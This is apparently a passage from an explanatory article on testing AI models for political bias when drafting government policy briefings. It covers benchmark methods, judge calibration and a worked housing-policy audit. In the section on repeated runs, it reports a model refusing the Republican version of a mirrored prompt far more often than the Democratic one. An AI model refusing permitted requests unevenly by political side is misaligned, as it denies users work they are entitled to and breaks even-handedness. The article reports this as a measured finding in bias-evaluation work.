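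In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three more models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. The scores don't form a clean trend because Anthropic routinely updates the test, which changes older models' results. Scores this close to 100% also make it hard to tell good models apart. But Anthropic has published the prompts and the judge's instructions, so a government could run only the analytical requests on the model its officials use.

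### Scoring one answer at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which the judge scores each answer separately. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each: one neutral, two mildly slanted (one liberal and one conservative) and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one claims that the country "is being invaded". The judge, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults:

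- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 means little unless it is compared with another model's score.

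The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. An official who pastes in a line from a minister's speech may therefore get a more slanted answer than one who first rewrites the question in neutral words.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. The figure would be low even for a fairly slanted model, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still low, but it is the more relevant rate for a policy department, where nearly every request is about policy.

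### Why do outside tests rank models differently?

Swedish researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, across 77 kinds of writing task. They classified each text as neutral, positive or negative and compared the results with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. Grok had been among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, and GPT had done worse.

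Both results could be right, because the tests measure different behaviour. Suppose one model writes equally strong cases for and against a rent cap on request, but recommends the cap whenever nobody specifies a side. Another takes no side by default, but writes a weaker case against the cap than for it. The first model would do better on Anthropic's test and the second on the Swedish one. The second would suit an official who wants a neutral list of options, and the first would suit one who wants the best case for each side.

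The models' instructions also differ between tests. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. A score for a company's chat app may therefore not apply to a government department's own tool, which may connect to the model directly, without the app's instructions. Tests also use different model versions, and the political centre in Sweden is different from that in the United States.

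Companies also train their models towards their own definitions. Anthropic trains Claude for the same even-handedness that its test measures. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means a high score partly shows that the training worked, and the same model may score lower under another definition. Companies can also choose which outside results to mention. When Anthropic defended Claude against claims that it was uniquely biased, it cited a ranking by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in which an earlier Claude model did better than most rivals.

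The tests sometimes agree. Anthropic's test and the *Washington Post*'s ranked Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT in the same order, although the newspaper tested newer versions.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on less prominent contests, such as ballot measures. Officials working on an obscure proposal are in a similar position, so a government testing models for embedded values should use plenty of obscure proposals as well as abortion and gun control.

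### Changing one feature at a time

Another method is to change one feature of the request, such as a term, the language, the word limit or the government it names, and keep the rest the same. An official could ask about "rent control" and then about "rent stabilisation", or describe the same housing scheme first as Vienna's and then as Singapore's. If the recommendation changes consistently, that feature influenced it.

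Researchers have found effects from all four features. Which government is named can affect criticism as well as ratings. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports that chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones.

This method needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers after a harmless rewording. Suppose changing "rent control" to "rent stabilisation" alters the recommendation in 6 of 20 tries, and a neutral paraphrase alters it in 5 of 20. The official would have little evidence that the term itself matters. The control should also match the real conditions, because *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan's role-play test of political values, found that paraphrasing made more difference in the later stages of a scenario than in the earlier ones.

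A model that gives the same slanted answer to every version will pass this test. When the answers differ, the test can't show which is better. The change may also alter relevant facts, since Vienna and Singapore have different housing laws.

Changing the value stated in a request can reveal a value judgement that the draft leaves unstated. An official preparing a briefing can send the same request three times, first with no stated value, then with an instruction to give most weight to the poorest tenants, and then with an instruction to give most weight to limiting public spending. If the first draft makes the same recommendation as the second but not the third, the model has probably assumed that the poorest tenants matter most, and the briefing should state this. If all three drafts recommend the same option, either that option is best on both values or the model did not follow the instructions.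 Asking how each option performs on each value should help to show which explanation is right.

Models usually follow instructions to support a value, oppose it or stay neutral. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas that set one value against another. In one, a government wants to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism, and the models could be asked to respond neutrally, as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value came through most strongly when the model had to support it, less strongly in neutral answers and least when the model had to oppose it, as the researchers had expected. They measured how strongly a text expressed a value but didn't test whether a policy recommendation changed.

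In the same study, models' priorities in concrete dilemmas also differed from their answers to an abstract questionnaire. In the dilemmas, caring for people close by and respecting tradition gained importance in all ten models, while conformity lost importance in nine. An office will therefore learn more by varying its real requests than by asking a model what it values.

### Repeated runs and other models

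A model's answers vary from run to run, so an official should send the same request several times, each in a new conversation, and then send it to models from other companies.

The Stochastic Parrot tested several models on 36 mirrored pairs of prompts. Two judges from outside Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rates could be from 82% to 100%, so the test can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's figure of 99%.

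The site's repeated runs are more informative. For one pair, about a "neighbor email", GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If the model were equally likely to refuse either version, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. At the observed rates, somebody who tried each version once would see the Republican one refused and the Democratic one answered only 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9).

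The study of policy rubrics found that different companies' models can disagree about a document's purpose even when they have the same text. An official can use such disagreements to see where a judgment is still open. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of neutrality, because most leading models lean the same way.

### Checking the page itself

An official can check a draft for missing options without running the model again. A second search, drawing on party programmes, experts and people the policy would affect, can provide a reference list of options. The official then marks which ones the draft includes and notes a reason for each absence. This can't catch an option that nobody consulted has thought of.

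Reviewers can find problems in the text by labelling its frames and value words. Two people separately mark every phrase that defines the problem, assigns a cause, sets a baseline or makes an evaluation. They then replace each phrase with an equally accurate alternative and check whether the passage still supports the recommendation. For instance, "housing shortage" suggests building more homes, while "rent crisis" suggests capping rents. Similarly, the rules that one party calls "red tape" may be "tenant protections" to another.

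A model can do the first round of labelling, but it will miss some frames, as the models in Pastorino and Moosavi's study of news summaries did. Labelling also can't detect what a text leaves out.

Reviewers with opposing views can catch both bad wording and omissions. Each reads the draft alone, marks anything unfair or missing, and says whether it puts their side's case as they would put it. This last check resembles the "Ideological Turing Test" that Anthropic wants Claude to pass, in which a model must describe a view in terms that its supporters would recognise and endorse. If both reviewers object to the same sentence, it probably needs rewriting. If only one objects, the drafter has to decide whether the complaint is fair. Reviewers can still miss an assumption that they share, just as two homeowners from rival parties may both forget about lodgers.

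AI companies use this kind of review for their models in general. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum. In April 2026, Anthropic was working with three outside groups to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Neither exercise can replace a review of the particular briefing a minister will read.

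### An audit of a housing briefing

Suppose a minister wants to make renting cheaper, and a model has drafted a page of options. An official lists 12 options, six from the left-wing party's programme and six from the right-wing party's, and checks the draft against the list. The official then sends the model the same request 20 more times.

| Option | Party | In the draft? | Appearances in 20 more runs |
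|---|---|---|---|
| City builds homes | Left | Yes | 19 |
| Affordable homes in every new development | Left | Yes | 18 |
| Cap on rents | Left | Yes | 17 |
| Larger housing allowances | Left | No | 11 |
| Tax on empty homes | Left | Yes | 9 |
| Stronger protection from eviction | Left | No | 6 |
| Faster building permits | Right | Yes | 19 |
| Taller buildings | Right | No | 8 |
| No parking requirements | Right | No | 4 |
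| Lower taxes on construction | Right | No | 4 |
| Sale of public land to builders | Right | No | 3 |
| Tax relief for first-time buyers | Right | No | 2 |

The draft includes four of the left's options and one of the right's. This split is weak evidence of bias by itself, because five options picked at random from 12, six from each side, would be at least this lopsided 24% of the time (192 of 792 possible selections).

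The 20 further runs are much better evidence than the first draft. They contain an average of 4.0 options from the left and 2.0 from the right, a smaller gap than in the first draft. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in an average, is then 1.3/√20, or about 0.29. The average gap of 2.0 is almost seven times as large, so this model has a stable tendency to list more options from the left than from the right in response to this request.

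The runs also help explain individual omissions. Larger housing allowances were missing from the draft but appeared in 11 of the 20 runs, so their absence was largely due to chance. The sale of public land appeared in only three runs, so an official who relied on this model would usually have to add it.

Repeating one request can't show how the model treats other housing questions. To find out, the department runs 100 independent mirrored pairs, each on a different question. A reader decides which side got the stronger case, and chooses the left in 62 pairs and the right in 38. If the model had no lean, each side should win about half, with a standard error of:

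√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The result is 12 points from 50%, or 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the lean is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the left's share runs from about 52% to 72%.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose instead that the department had used 20 pairs on each of five topics, and that results within a topic had a correlation of 0.3. The 100 pairs would carry only as much information as:

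100 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 15 independent pairs

The standard error would rise to about 13 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked their results for this problem. All 40 of their comparisons between opposing wordings were statistically significant at first, and 38 still were after they allowed for similarity within topics.

A stable lean doesn't prove the draft is bad. If the minister needs lower rents within a year, leaving out taller buildings might be justified, because they take years to build. But then the draft should have left out the city's own building programme for the same reason.

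The reference list also contains judgments. If the official had merged faster permits, taller buildings and parking rules into "looser planning rules", the right would have four options instead of six, and the draft would include a quarter of them rather than a sixth. A list drawn from two parties leaves out anything neither proposes, such as housing co-operatives. Showing the list to both parties before the audit would at least let them challenge these choices.

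### Can a model judge be trusted?

If a model had chosen the winner of each pair, the 62–38 result could reflect the judge's slant instead of the drafter's. The judges in *PoliticsBench* showed such a slant when they scored a balanced text at 15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Khetan and Khetan also had them score a left-leaning text (50.1) and a right-leaning one (−62.3), so the judges could at least tell the texts apart.

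Subtracting 15.5 from every score would change some of the study's conclusions. Claude's average would fall from 24.8 to 9.3. Grok's would move from −7.8 to −23.3, which is clearly on the right. The correction is rough, because it relies on a single text that somebody judged to be balanced.

The housing department could calibrate its judge in a similar way. Suppose it collects 100 pairs that reviewers from both parties consider equally strong, and the judge prefers the left's case in 56 of them. The model's apparent lean then shrinks from 12 points to 6 (62 − 56). The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the department no longer has good evidence of a lean.

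Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared slant. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely with one another. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated with those of three students about as well as the students' scores correlated with each other. But correlation doesn't reveal a constant slant, because two judges' scores still correlate perfectly if one judge places every text 15 points further left than the other does.

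In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers as well as its rivals'. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two judges who each rated 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree on 82% of them even if they assigned the ratings at random (0.9² + 0.1²).

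Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude sometimes disagreed as judges. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, whereas Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems better for briefings, because a paragraph without substance gives a minister nothing to weigh. The choice of judge most affected Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model.

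A test may also be unreliable if it was in a model's training data. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, expanded a 1996 questionnaire to 200 questions on which "yes" always favoured more economic or personal freedom. They pushed models to the left or right, mainly by showing them example answers, and measured how far the replies moved. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models moved in unexpected ways. This suggests the models were responding partly to a questionnaire they had seen in training. Many of the models were small, and newer, larger ones behaved more predictably. A government can reduce the risk by building its test from its own past requests, which are less likely to be in a model's training data, and wording half of them in each direction.

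Even a good audit soon goes out of date. The journalist Maxim Lott runs a website, Tracking AI, that gives chatbots a political questionnaire every day. A department doesn't need to test that often, but it should repeat its audit whenever the supplier changes the model or its system prompt.

### Before a draft reaches the minister

A single office can't run 100 mirrored pairs for every briefing, so a central team should do that when a model changes. The office could use a shorter routine for each important draft. Nobody appears to have tested one like this, so it is only a starting point:

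1. Write down the minister's aim and which standard of neutrality the briefing should meet.
2. Have a colleague who hasn't seen the draft list options from party programmes, experts and people the policy would affect.
3. Run the request five times in new conversations, and once on another company's model. Keep the prompt, the date and the models' names with the draft.
4. Compare all the options with the colleague's list. Add any that are missing, or record why they don't belong.
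5. Run the request again with a different stated value. If the recommendation changes, name the value it depends on in the briefing.
6. Mark the problem definition, baseline, time horizon and value words, and try an equally accurate alternative for each.
7. Give the draft and the prompt to two colleagues who disagree about the policy. Ask each of them to name the least fair sentence and the most important omission.

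Running the model five times will find some missing options but not all. An option that the model includes 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of appearing at least once in five runs, but one that it includes 10% of the time has only a 41% chance. An office with time for only one check should compare the draft with a colleague's own list of options, because a minister reading the draft can question loaded words in it but can't question an option it omits.
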